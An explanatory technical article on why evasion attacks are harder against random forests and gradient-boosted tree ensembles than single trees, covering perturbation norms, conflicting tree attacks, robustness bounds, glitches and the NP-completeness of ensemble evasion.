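# Why combining many decision trees complicates evasion attacks on random forests and gradient-boosted ensembles

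## Decision trees, their ensembles, and what an evasion attack is

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign inputs to classes. An evasion attack changes an input at prediction time to make a trained classifier misclassify it, without altering the model or its training data. For example, a spammer might reword a message, or someone who controls an infected computer might change the size and timing of the packets it sends. Classifiers that filter messages or network traffic often use random forests or gradient-boosted trees, both of which combine many decision trees. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, calls these tree ensembles the strongest and most widely used option for tabular records of network traffic.

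Combining trees affects how much computation an attacker needs to find an input change that causes a misclassification, and it may also affect how large that change has to be. These two effects are easily confused, but an ensemble can be very hard to search exhaustively and still misclassify an input after a tiny change.

### A decision tree and its leaf boxes

A decision tree sorts an input through a series of threshold tests. For example, a toy spam filter might use two features, the number of links in a message and the number of exclamation marks. The first test, at the root of the tree, is whether the message has at most 5 links. If it does, the second test is whether it has at most 4 exclamation marks; otherwise, the limit is 3. The tree labels messages that pass the second test as legitimate (−1) and the others as spam (+1). A message with 7 links and 6 exclamation marks fails both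 tests, so the tree labels it as spam.

The end points of a tree are its leaves. Every test on the way to a leaf confines one feature to one side of a threshold, so the inputs that reach a given leaf fill a box whose sides run parallel to the feature axes. This is the leaf box. The toy tree has four:

| Leaf | Links | Exclamation marks | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | at most 5 | at most 4 | legitimate (−1) |
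| B | at most 5 | more than 4 | spam (+1) |
| C | more than 5 | at most 3 | legitimate (−1) |
| D | more than 5 | more than 3 | spam (+1) |

The boxes cover the whole space without overlapping, and the output is constant inside each. A change to the input that crosses no threshold therefore leaves the output the same, however many features it alters.

*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) summarises the greedy algorithm that builds decision trees in practice. The algorithm puts all the training examples at the root, picks the feature and threshold that best separate the classes, and then repeats this on each of the two resulting groups.

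### Forests and boosted ensembles as sums

A single tree tends to overfit, meaning that it fits chance patterns in its training data. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, addressed this by combining many trees that differ at random. For each tree, the algorithm draws a bootstrap sample, which is the same size as the training set but drawn from it with replacement, so it omits about a third of the examples. At each node, the algorithm considers only a small random selection of features and chooses the best split among them. Each tree then casts one vote, and the forest predicts the class with the most votes.

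The gain in accuracy can be large. On a letter-recognition dataset with 26 classes, Breiman estimated the error of the individual trees at 19.8%, while the forest of 100 trees had a test error of 3.5%. On a diabetes dataset the error fell less, from 33.1% to 24.2%. The individual trees worked under the random restrictions just described, so a single tree grown without them would probably do somewhat better. scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, the current guide to a widely used Python library, attributes such improvements to averaging diverse trees, which cancels some of their errors.

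That library averages the class probabilities that the trees output, whereas Breiman's method counts the trees' votes. Suppose three trees give an email spam probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. A majority vote would classify it as legitimate, two to one, but the average is 0.57, so the forest classifies it as spam. Under averaging, an attacker can make progress by lowering the first tree's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, even though that tree still classifies the email as spam.

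Gradient boosting starts from a constant and adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors that remain in the sum so far. Each new tree fits the negative gradient of a loss function at the current outputs. With the usual log-loss, this is the true label (0 or 1) minus the current predicted probability. The leaves therefore hold real numbers instead of classes. Each tree's output is typically multiplied by a small factor, the learning rate, and the score $F(x)$ is the sum of the starting constant and these scaled outputs. The sigmoid function $\sigma(F) = 1/(1+e^{-F})$ turns the score into a probability. Since $\sigma(0) = 1/2$, the model predicts the positive class exactly when $F(x) > 0$. Boosted trees are usually shallow, unlike the deep trees typical of random forests.

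For two classes, all three schemes have the same form. With $K$ trees, let $v_k(x)$ be the contribution of tree $k$ on input $x$. Then

$$f(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k(x), \qquad \text{predicted class} = \operatorname{sign} f(x).$$

For a majority vote, $v_k$ is +1 or −1. For averaged probabilities, it is the tree's probability minus one half. For boosting, it is the leaf value, and the starting constant counts as one more tree with a single leaf. A cut-off other than zero only adds another constant. Zaro's detectors, for instance, need a nonzero cut-off because their thresholds allow false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic. With more than two classes, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) treats each pairing of the true class with another class as a separate two-class problem.

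The distance of this sum from zero is the margin. In a forest of 101 voting trees that splits 71 to 30, the sum is 41, and an attacker has to flip 21 trees to reverse the outcome. In a boosted ensemble, the margin doesn't determine how many trees must flip, because leaf values differ in size and one tree can outweigh several others. Breiman used the average margin, $s$, to bound the ordinary error of a forest by $\bar\rho(1-s^2)/s^2$, where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between trees. The bound is therefore lower when trees err on different inputs. But it applies to inputs drawn at random from the data, so it offers no guarantee against evasion, where an attacker chooses the input.

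### How to measure an attack

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem: given an input, find the nearest one that the classifier labels differently. The distance to it is the minimal perturbation. For a classifier $c$, an input $x$ and a change $\delta$,

$$r^*(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x+\delta) \neq c(x).$$

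The meaning of "nearest" depends on the norm used to measure the size of $\delta$. Four norms are common, and Kantchelian and colleagues describe the kind of change that minimising each one tends to produce.

- L0 is the number of features changed. It favours changes to very few features, each as large as need be.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, which also favours few features but charges for the size of each change.
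- L2 is the straight-line length $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. It favours small changes over more features.
- L∞ is the largest single change, and favours a small shift spread over many features.

Under L∞, the attacker can change every feature by the full allowance. Under L1 or L2, changing one feature leaves less of the allowance for the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, show that this dependence can make the attacker's problem harder to solve exactly. A change of 5 links is also not comparable to a change of 5 milliseconds, so researchers usually rescale the features first.

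Often the question is only whether an attack exists within a stated budget $k$. Calzavara and colleagues call a classifier stable on an input if no change of size at most $k$ alters its prediction, and robust if it is stable and its prediction is correct. Robustness requires correctness because a filter that labels every message spam is stable but useless. If $f(x)$ is the sum over trees and the true label $y$ is +1 or −1, the classifier is correct when $yf(x) > 0$. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) tests for robustness by checking whether the smallest value of $yf(x+\delta)$ within the budget is above zero.

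Adversarial accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the classifier is robust in this sense. The success rate of an attack is usually the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack causes the classifier to get wrong. If a filter classifies 95% of messages correctly and an attack causes it to misclassify a fifth of those, it is still correct on 76% of all messages.

Neither figure can be interpreted without the budget. Zaro ran the same attack at several budgets against a small convolutional neural network that detects malicious network flows (records of single connections). The network still detected 99.7% of the altered flows at an L∞ budget of 0.05, 90.9% at 0.2, and only 18.7% at 0.5. In raw units, the smallest budget lets the attacker multiply a typical feature by about 1.2 and the largest by about 5, which Zaro regards as a stress test rather than a realistic attack. Researchers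 could report this attack as a near-total failure or a clear success, depending on which budget they chose. The budget also covers which features the attacker can change. Zaro's attacker could alter 42 of 82, but not those that depend on the victim's replies.

Attacks also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attack can read the model, which for a tree ensemble means every threshold and leaf value. A black-box attack can only submit inputs and see either a score or just the predicted label. More access does not always make an attack stronger. The 18.7% above came from a black-box search, while a white-box attack that followed the network's gradients left detection at 22.0%. That difference is well within the variation between training runs.

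Attack results can also make a model look more robust than it is. A successful attack shows only that the minimal perturbation is no larger than the change it found, and a failed attack shows very little. Chen and colleagues measured the size of this error in 2019 on a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A black-box attack with access only to predicted labels found changes with an average L∞ size of 0.152. An exact attack, which is guaranteed to find the minimal perturbation if allowed to finish, put the true average at 0.057, so the weaker attack had overstated the model's robustness by a factor of more than two and a half. The gap can be smaller. On Zaro's random forest in 2026, a black-box search at budget 0.2 left 99.8% of malicious flows detected, and an exact solver then proved that at least 99.8% of the flows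 it checked had no evasion within the budget.

### The exact attack on a single tree

For one tree, the minimal perturbation is easy to compute. Chen and colleagues give the procedure for L∞, and Wang and colleagues extend it to the other norms.

1. Compute the box of every leaf. The root's box is the whole space. Passing down through a test "feature $t$ is at most $\eta$" changes only the interval for feature $t$: the left child keeps the part up to $\eta$, and the right child keeps the part above it.
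2. For every leaf with the wrong label, measure how far the input lies from its box. A feature already inside its interval needs no change. Any other feature moves to the nearest end of its interval. The norm of the resulting list of changes is the distance to the box.
3. Take the smallest of these distances.

The result is exact because every input lies in exactly one leaf box. A successful attack must move the input into a box with the wrong label, and step 2 finds the smallest change that reaches each such box. Moving each feature as little as possible minimises all four norms at once, so one list of changes per leaf works for all of them.

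In the toy filter, the message with 7 links and 6 exclamation marks falls in box D. The spammer wants it labeled "legitimate", which is the label of boxes A and C.

| Target box | Change needed | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 fewer links, 2 fewer exclamation marks | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| C | 3 fewer exclamation marks | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

By L0 or L1 the best attack is to delete three exclamation marks. By L2 or L∞ it is better to delete two links and two exclamation marks. The minimal perturbation is 1, 3, 2.83 or 2, depending on the norm, and each value settles the question for every budget. With an L∞ budget of 2 the tree is not robust on this message; with an L1 budget of 2 it is. (Both targets here lie on the "at most" side of their thresholds, so the attacker can stop exactly on the line. To enter a box from below, the input has to go slightly past the threshold.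 Kantchelian and colleagues allow 0.0001 for this in their software.)

The computation is fast. A tree with $n$ nodes over $d$ features has at most $n$ boxes of $d$ intervals each, so computing the boxes and then the distances takes a number of steps proportional to $nd$, written $O(nd)$. For a tree with 1,000 nodes and 784 features, the pixel count of a small digit image, that is about a million elementary operations. The boxes do not depend on the input, so the attacker computes them once and reuses them for every message. Chen and colleagues also describe a version for L∞ that tracks the distance in a single pass through the tree and takes only $O(n)$ steps.

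The same procedure can run on each tree of an ensemble separately, in time proportional to the total number of nodes. But to reverse a vote among 101 trees, the attacker needs a single input that lies in wrong-label boxes of at least 51 of them. The smallest changes that fool two trees may require incompatible values of the same feature. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the general problem for ensembles is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

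## How one input change can push trees in opposite directions

Two attacks that each flip one tree are incompatible if they need different values of the same feature, so the attacker cannot make both at once. For example, one may raise a feature that the other has to lower.

Calzavara and colleagues give an example with three trees whose root tests all use the same feature, with thresholds at 10, 12 and 17. The input has the value 11 and the correct label +, and all three trees vote +. The attacker can change the feature by at most 2, to any value from 9 to 13. Lowering it to 10 flips the first tree, and raising it above 12 flips the second, so neither tree is robust on this input. But no value is both at most 10 and above 12, and the third threshold is out of reach, so at least two trees always stay correct and the majority vote is still +. Adding the two attacks together doesn't help, because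 one subtracts 2 and the other adds 2, which gives back the original input.

This kind of conflict requires thresholds that are close together. An attacker can move a feature up or down by the budget, so the reachable values span twice the budget, here 4. The thresholds at 12 and 17 are 5 apart, so the attacker can't reach both from the same input. At 14 the attacker can cross only the threshold at 12, at 16 only the one at 17, and at 15 neither. In a large-spread ensemble, every pair of trees has this separation on every feature, so incompatible attacks within the budget are impossible.

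### The vote along one feature

Now suppose each tree has only its root test, which makes it a decision stump (a tree with one split). Tree 1 votes + when the value is above 10, tree 2 when it is at most 12, and tree 3 when it is at most 17.

| Value of the feature | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | − | + | + | + |
| above 10, up to 12 | + | + | + | + |
| above 12, up to 17 | + | − | + | + |
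| above 17 | + | − | − | − |

Moving the feature from 11 by 1 in either direction flips only one tree's vote. (These distances ignore the tiny extra amount needed to cross a threshold from below.) Lowering it further flips no others, since trees 2 and 3 vote + on every low value. The majority changes only above 17, so the minimal perturbation is 6, even though two of the three trees are only 1 away from a wrong answer.

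If tree 3 always voted +, the minimal perturbation would be infinite, because no value of the feature would flip both of the other trees, even though a change of 1 could flip either one. An ensemble can therefore be completely stable on an input where small changes could flip most of its trees individually.

### A lower bound for voting

In general, the distances of the individual trees set a lower limit on the distance of the ensemble. Suppose $K$ trees vote, with $K$ odd, and $c$ of them are correct on an input $x$ that the ensemble classifies correctly. The prediction changes once at most $(K-1)/2$ correct votes remain, so the attacker has to flip at least

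$$k = c - \frac{K-1}{2}$$

of the correct trees. The exact single-tree procedure gives the minimal perturbation of each correct tree. Sort these distances from smallest to largest as $r_{(1)} \le r_{(2)} \le \dots \le r_{(c)}$. Then

$$r^*(x) \ge r_{(k)}.$$

Any change that reverses the vote flips at least $k$ correct trees, and its size is at least the distance of every tree it flips. So it is at least as large as the largest of those $k$ distances, which cannot be smaller than the $k$-th smallest distance on the list. Trees that were wrong from the start don't weaken the argument, because if the change corrects some of them, the attacker has to flip even more of the others. The argument doesn't depend on the norm, so it holds for L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

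A voting forest is therefore never easier to fool than the most fragile of its correct trees. But it can be just as easy to fool when the vote is 51 to 50, because $k$ is then 1 and the bound is that tree's distance.

In the three-tree example, the distances are 1, 1 and 6, and two trees must flip, so the bound is 1, but the true value is 6. Under L∞, the excess of 5 measures the incompatibility, because a change of size $r_{(k)}$ would be enough if the $k$ flips requiring the smallest changes didn't interfere with each other or with the trees that are already wrong. Under the other norms, some of the excess may arise only because the attacker has to make several changes. For example, suppose three trees each test a different feature and each is 1 away from flipping. The flips don't conflict, and the ensemble's L∞ distance is 1. But the attacker has to change two features, so the L1 distance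 is 2 and the L2 distance is 1.41.

When the smallest changes that flip two trees conflict, an attacker may still be able to flip both with larger changes if the trees have more than one split. Suppose tree 1 votes + only if the original feature is above 10 and a second feature, currently 0, is below 3. The tree's minimal perturbation is still 1, so the bound stays at 1. The attacker can now flip tree 1 by raising the second feature by 3, which leaves the first feature free to rise by 1 and flip tree 2. Under L∞, the minimal perturbation for the ensemble falls from 6 to 3.

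Checking the trees two at a time is also not enough. Chen and colleagues prove that if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a common region, and they use this to restate the search for an attack as a graph problem. So once an attacker has chosen a target leaf in each tree, any conflict must involve two leaves that require incompatible values of one feature. But the attacker may need different leaves of the same tree for different pairs. Suppose one tree is wrong when a feature lies between 0 and 2, a second when it lies between 1 and 3, and a third when it lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. An attacker can fool any two of these trees with a single value, but no value fools all three.

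### When the trees add scores

In a boosted ensemble the same conflict may give no protection. Keep the three thresholds, and let the trees contribute scores instead of votes.

| Value of the feature | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 10 | −1.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| above 10, up to 12 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| above 12, up to 17 | +0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
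| above 17 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

Every tree has the same sign in every row as before. At 11 the sum is 0.9, so the prediction is positive. At 10 the sum is −1.0, so the minimal perturbation has dropped from 6 to 1. Trees 1 and 2 still conflict, since no value makes both negative, but the attacker no longer needs both. Crossing the threshold at 10 lowers tree 1's score by 1.9, more than twice the margin, and the positive scores of the other two trees are too small to offset it. In the other direction, trees 2 and 3 can together lower the sum by 0.9 to exactly zero, which counts as negative, but only after a move of 6.

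A single tree has less influence in a random forest than in a boosted ensemble. If the forest uses majority voting, every tree's vote counts equally. If it averages probabilities, each tree contributes between −0.5 and 0.5 relative to the 0.5 threshold, so flipping one tree shifts the sum by at most 1. Boosting sets no fixed limit on leaf values, so conflicts between the input changes needed to fool different trees protect boosted ensembles less reliably than forests.

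*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) defines a leaf's adversarial gain as the amount by which moving to that leaf shifts the score towards the wrong class. In the table, tree 1 has a gain of 1.9 for a move of 1, tree 2 a gain of 0.5 for a move of 1, and tree 3 a gain of 0.4 for a move of 6. When trees vote, all flips are equally useful, so the attacker can rank them by the size of the move alone, but there may be no such ranking when trees add scores. In an example from the same paper, a tree gives an input of the negative class a score of 0.2. Changing one feature by 1 raises the score to 0.3, and changing another by 5 raises it to 0.8. Which change helps the attacker more depends on the margin and on the changes available in the other trees.

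The sum of the trees' scores can change sign even if no single tree's score does. If one tree's score falls from +0.9 to +0.1 while another stays at −0.5, the sum goes from +0.4 to −0.4. A bound for boosted ensembles therefore has to use the scores themselves rather than the number of trees that flip.

### Treating each tree separately

The simplest way to get such a bound is to find the worst score each tree can give within the budget and add these up. With $v_i$ for the contribution of tree $i$, $y$ for the true label and $\varepsilon$ for the budget,

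$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \sum_{i=1}^{K} y\,v_i(x+\delta) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,v_i(x+\delta).$$

The left side is the true worst case, in which the same change $\delta$ applies to all the trees. On the right, each tree is minimized separately with its own $\delta$, as if the attacker could give each tree a different altered copy of the input. A real attacker can't do this, so the right side overstates the attacker's power. The input is certainly robust if the right side is above zero, but may or may not be robust otherwise. The bound is fast to compute because it needs only one check of the reachable leaves in each tree.

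In the voting example with a budget of 2, the separate worst cases are −1 for tree 1, −1 for tree 2 and +1 for tree 3. Their sum is −1, which suggests that an attack might exist, but the true worst case is +1 because one of the first two trees always stays correct. For votes, this bound is equivalent to the $k$-th smallest distance, since the sum of the worst cases turns negative exactly when the budget reaches $r_{(k)}$. In the scoring example, the same budget gives −1.5 − 0.2 + 0.2 = −1.5, while the true worst case is −1.0. The bound is again too pessimistic, but in this case an attack does exist.

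Chen and colleagues describe the same bound as treating every leaf box of one tree as if it overlapped every leaf box of the others. They tighten it by solving small groups of trees exactly and adding up the groups' worst cases. In the voting example, it is enough to group trees 1 and 2. Their sum can never fall below 0, and tree 3 adds 1, so the new bound is +1, the true value. In their 2019 tests on a boosted ensemble of 20 trees, the distance within which the method could rule out an attack rose to the exact minimal perturbation as the groups grew. On ordinary boosted models for nine datasets of various sizes, modest groups gave between 66% and 100% of the exact distance.

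*Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) computes the exact worst case for decision stumps under L∞. It groups the stumps by the feature they test. The total score of all stumps on one feature depends only on that feature's value, so the method lists the intervals between their thresholds, as in the tables above, and takes the lowest total within the attacker's reach. The sum of these minima over the features is the worst case for the whole ensemble, because L∞ lets the attacker choose every feature independently. This calculation accounts for every conflict between stumps and takes roughly as long as sorting the thresholds. Deeper trees don't allow this shortcut, because the effect of one feature can depend on the values of others.

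The same paper measured how pessimistic the per-tree bound is on trained models. For boosted trees of depth 4, it compared the exact share of test inputs that the model misclassifies or that some L∞ change within the budget can flip with the share implied by the bound. The four datasets with the largest differences were these:

| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary trees, exact | Ordinary trees, bound | Robustly trained trees, exact | Robustly trained trees, bound |
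|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 89.6% | 100% | 3.8% | 4.1% |
| RNA sequences (cod-rna) | 0.025 | 37.6% | 47.1% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 55.2% | 61.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 0.3 | 90.7% | 96.0% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

These figures also allow an estimate of how much protection incompatible attacks gave. Under L∞, the trees' separate worst cases can fail to occur together only because of conflicts over features. An input that is robust even though its bound is zero or below therefore owes its robustness to these conflicts. For the ordinary trees, such inputs made up 10.4% of the test set on the digits 2 and 6, 9.5% on the RNA data, and at most 1.2% on the four datasets left out of the table. On the digits 2 and 6, they were the only robust inputs, because the bound certified none, and almost 90% of the test set remained open to attack.

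In 2024, Calzavara and colleagues showed that the per-tree bound is exact for large-spread boosted ensembles under L∞, because the bound leaves out only conflicts between trees and those ensembles have none.

### Margins, diversity and flat regions

An ensemble may resist a change for reasons other than incompatible attacks, and the voting bound helps to separate these causes. A larger margin raises $k$, the number of trees that must flip. If the input is in a flat region, where small changes cross no threshold, the distances $r_{(1)}, r_{(2)}, \dots$ are larger. Under L∞, incompatibility accounts for any remaining gap between $r_{(k)}$ and the true minimal perturbation.

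A forest can have a large vote margin even when its trees don't conflict. For example, a forest of 101 copies of tree 1 votes 101 to 0 at the value 11 and 0 to 101 at the value 10. All the trees switch their votes together, so flipping the forest's prediction takes no larger an input change than flipping a single tree's.

A conflict between trees helps the defender only if the margin is large enough that the attacker must flip trees on both sides of the conflict. Suppose we add two trees that always vote − to the three original voting trees. At 11 the vote is now 3 to 2 for +. Trees 1 and 2 still conflict, but the attacker needs to flip only one of them, so a move of 1 in either direction reverses the majority.

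The 101 copies lacked both diversity and incompatibility, so they don't show how the two differ. Suppose three trees test three different features, each voting + when its feature is above 10, and all three features of an input are 11. These trees may well make mistakes on different inputs, and this kind of low correlation lowers Breiman's bound on ordinary error. Yet lowering all three features by 1, a change of size 1 under L∞, flips every tree. Trees conflict only when they share a feature and respond to it in opposite ways. Spreading the features across the trees makes them more diverse but removes opportunities for conflict.

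In practice, trees do share features. In 2023, Calzavara and colleagues found that in the ordinary random forests they trained, any two trees had thresholds too close together for a large-spread ensemble. They attributed this to a few important features that recur in many trees, often with the same thresholds. When two trees have close thresholds on a feature, a small change to it can push their votes in opposite directions or in the same direction. For example, if both trees vote + when the feature is above 10, lowering it past 10 flips both votes. The number of close thresholds is therefore a poor measure of protection unless one also knows which way each tree responds.

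The robustly trained trees in the table above owe much more of their robustness to flat regions, where a small input change leaves a tree's output the same, than to conflicts between trees. On the digits 2 and 6, the exact error under attack was 3.8% and the bound was 4.1%, so conflicts protected only 0.3% of the inputs. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* offers an explanation based on where the thresholds lie. More than 80% of the pixels in these images are exactly 0 or 1, and the robust model placed almost all its thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 but crosses almost none of these thresholds. The ordinary model had many thresholds close to 0 or 1, which tiny changes can cross.

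### Scores that fall and rise again

When trees respond to a feature in opposite ways, their sum can change direction as the feature increases. In the voting example, the sum of the votes is 1 up to 10, 3 between 10 and 12, 1 between 12 and 17, and −1 after 17. The input at 11 is safe from small changes because the sum stays above zero on both sides. The two extra trees that always vote − lower the sum by 2 everywhere, so the prediction is + only between 10 and 12. The same conflict can therefore protect an input or leave it exposed on both sides, depending on how far the sum is above zero.

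The trees' combined score can also dip below zero over a narrow range of input values. Suppose one tree gives +1 up to 10 and −1 above, a second gives −1 up to 12 and +1 above, and a third always gives +0.5. The sum is 0.5 up to 10, −1.5 between 10 and 12, and 0.5 again above 12. From the value 9, adding 2 flips the prediction but adding 4 doesn't. An attacker who can change the value by up to 4 and tries only the ends of that range, 5 and 13, would wrongly conclude that no allowed change flips the prediction.

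Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, call such a reversal a glitch. Formally, it consists of three inputs $x^-$, $x$ and $x^+$ that differ only in feature $i$, with $x$ in the middle, such that the output at $x$ is either lower than at both of the others or higher than at both. Its magnitude compares the smaller of the two jumps with the distance over which they happen:

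$$\frac{\min\{|f(x)-f(x^-)|,\ |f(x)-f(x^+)|\}}{|x_i^+ - x_i^-|}.$$

In the canyon above, both jumps are 2 and the smallest possible gap between the outer inputs is just over 2, so the magnitude is close to 1. If a model's output only rises or only falls as a feature increases, the model has no glitches along that feature.

Two different thresholds on the feature must lie between the outer inputs. Chandra and colleagues state that these thresholds belong to two different trees, but they prove only that two thresholds exist. A single tree can produce a glitch by testing the same feature twice, for instance by giving a negative score between 10 and 12 and a positive score elsewhere. A glitch in an ensemble is therefore good evidence of a reversal but weaker evidence that separate trees caused it.

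Chandra and colleagues built a tool called Vikriti to find glitches. It represents the ensemble as a mixed-integer linear program, a system of linear constraints in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The program contains three copies of the ensemble, one for each input of the glitch. In each copy, yes-or-no variables record the outcome of every threshold test, and others record which leaf the input reaches in each tree. Other constraints make the three inputs equal in all features but one, put them in order along that feature, and require the predicted class to flip and then flip back. A general-purpose solver then searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. It can look for a glitch of at least a given magnitude in a chosen feature, or for the largest glitch in the model. The three inputs don't have to be real data points.

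The search found glitches in almost all of the 15 models tested, which had between 4 and 1,000 trees. Ten came from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, with one ordinary and one robustly trained ensemble for each of five datasets. Robust training reduced the number of features with glitches on some datasets, but it didn't remove glitches. The ordinary web-spam model had glitches of magnitude above 0.001 along 98 of its 99 features, and the robust version had them along at least 68 of 76. On a breast-cancer dataset the numbers were 3 of 8 and 1 of 8, while on the ijcnn1 dataset both versions had glitches along 12 of 22 features.

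The most striking case came from another breast-cancer model, which uses measurements of cell nuclei to estimate how likely a lump is to be malignant. One feature is the average number of concave points in the cells' outlines, and higher values usually indicate a greater likelihood of cancer. As this feature rose from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then to 0.0539, with everything else fixed, the model's output fell from 0.80 to 0.29 and then rose to 0.71. Three oncologists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly. But the fixed features include a standard error of −0.6, and a standard error cannot be negative, so no patient could have this record. The example proves that the model's output can drop and recover sharply over a small range of inputs, but not that this could happen with a real case. It also fits Chandra and colleagues' conjecture, which they have yet to test, that most glitches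 arise where the training data are sparse.

In a second experiment, Chandra and colleagues searched small neighbourhoods around randomly chosen test inputs for each of the ten paired models. Across the models, they found 5,440 inputs whose prediction some small change could flip, but only 177 glitches. Near real inputs, most successful evasions therefore don't seem to depend on a narrow range of values that a slightly larger step along the same feature would overshoot. The number of glitches varied widely between models. The ordinary web-spam model had 72, while its robust counterpart and both versions of a 1,000-tree digit model had none.

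These searches count a reversal only if the predicted class changes twice, so they miss the protective case, in which opposing trees move the score up and down without changing the prediction. A random test of the same ten models gives a rough idea of how often outputs reverse at all. In each model, between 0.6% and 35% of the 10,000 sampled points violated monotonicity, meaning that the output did not move consistently in one direction.

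*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the input space is vulnerable. Its tool, XCount, divides the space into regions and counts those in which a small change to a chosen set of features can cause a misclassification. This count can distinguish a model with one isolated weak spot from one with weak spots everywhere, which a search for the single worst glitch cannot do. However, the count does not separate cases where the trees' outputs move in opposite directions from cases where they all move the same way.

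## Why the smallest evasion is hard to compute

In 2016, Kantchelian and colleagues published a proof that evading a tree ensemble is NP-complete, even if the attacker will accept a change of any size.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most researchers believe that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP. Evasion is in NP because a proposed attack can be checked by running the altered input through the trees once. Kantchelian and colleagues show that evasion is also NP-complete by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a tree ensemble.

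### From a logical formula to an ensemble

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses. Each clause joins three true-or-false variables with "or", and may negate some of them. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes all the clauses true. The number of possible assignments doubles with each added variable, from 8 for three variables to about $10^{30}$ for 100.

The translation into trees has three parts.

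1. Each variable becomes a feature. A value above 0.5 means true, and any other value means false.
2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's variables one after another. Exactly one of its leaves corresponds to the clause being false.
3. That leaf outputs minus the number of trees. All the other leaves output 1.

Suppose the formula has $m$ clauses, so the ensemble has $m$ trees. If an assignment makes every clause true, the outputs add up to $m$. If a clause is false, its tree contributes $-m$ and the other trees contribute at most $m-1$, so the sum is at most $-1$. The ensemble therefore predicts the positive class exactly on the assignments that satisfy the formula. An algorithm that could always find a positive input, or report correctly that none exists, would solve 3-SAT.

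One example formula has three variables and four clauses: ($a$ or $b$ or $c$), (not $a$ or $b$ or $c$), ($a$ or not $b$ or $c$), and ($a$ or $b$ or not $c$). Each clause is false on exactly one assignment. In the table, 0 stands for false and 1 for true.

| $a, b, c$ | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Tree 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | −4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | +1 | −4 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
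| 0, 1, 0 | +1 | +1 | −4 | +1 | −1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −4 | −1 |
| any two or all three true | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +4 |

When all three variables start false, the attacker needs to flip only tree 1, and setting any one of them to true does so. But setting $a$ alone to true sends tree 2 to its −4 leaf, and setting $b$ or $c$ alone does the same to tree 3 or tree 4. While $b$ and $c$ are false, tree 1 outputs +1 only if $a$ is true and tree 2 only if $a$ is false, so no value of $a$ makes both output +1. In this formula, the attacker can resolve the conflict by setting $b$ to true as well, since tree 2 then outputs +1 whatever $a$ is. In a formula with hundreds of variables, each such fix can cause new conflicts in other trees, and every known algorithm takes exponential time on some formulas.

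If the formula also contains the other four possible clauses on these variables, no assignment satisfies it. The ensemble then has eight trees, each of which outputs +1 on seven of the eight assignments, but their sum is −1 on every assignment.

The proof uses leaves of very unequal size, which a majority vote doesn't allow, but a small change adapts it to voting. Let each clause tree vote + when its clause is true and − when it is false, and add $m-1$ trees that always vote −. The majority is + only if all $m$ clause trees vote +. In the example, three extra trees make the vote 4 to 3 in favor of + for a satisfying assignment, and at best 3 to 4 for any other. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, prove the corresponding hardness result for majority votes over trees of constant size. They study explanations, looking for a set of features whose change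 would alter a prediction. The smallest such set is also the minimal perturbation under L0.

Merging the ensemble into one tree and running the fast single-tree procedure doesn't avoid the difficulty either. In principle, one can always merge the trees by attaching a copy of the second to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, but the merged tree can become exponentially large. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) point out in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that no polynomial-time method can merge every tree ensemble into a single tree unless P = NP.

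A real attacker usually already knows an input of the other class. A spammer, for example, has plenty of legitimate messages to copy, and the hard part is finding one close to the spam. The reduction can be extended to this case. Every tree gets a new first test on an extra feature $z$, which starts at 0. If $z$ is above 100, the tree outputs 1; otherwise it tests its clause as before. The attacker then knows that setting $z$ to 101 makes the prediction positive. But if each feature may change by at most 1, the attacker can't use that input and still has to solve the formula.

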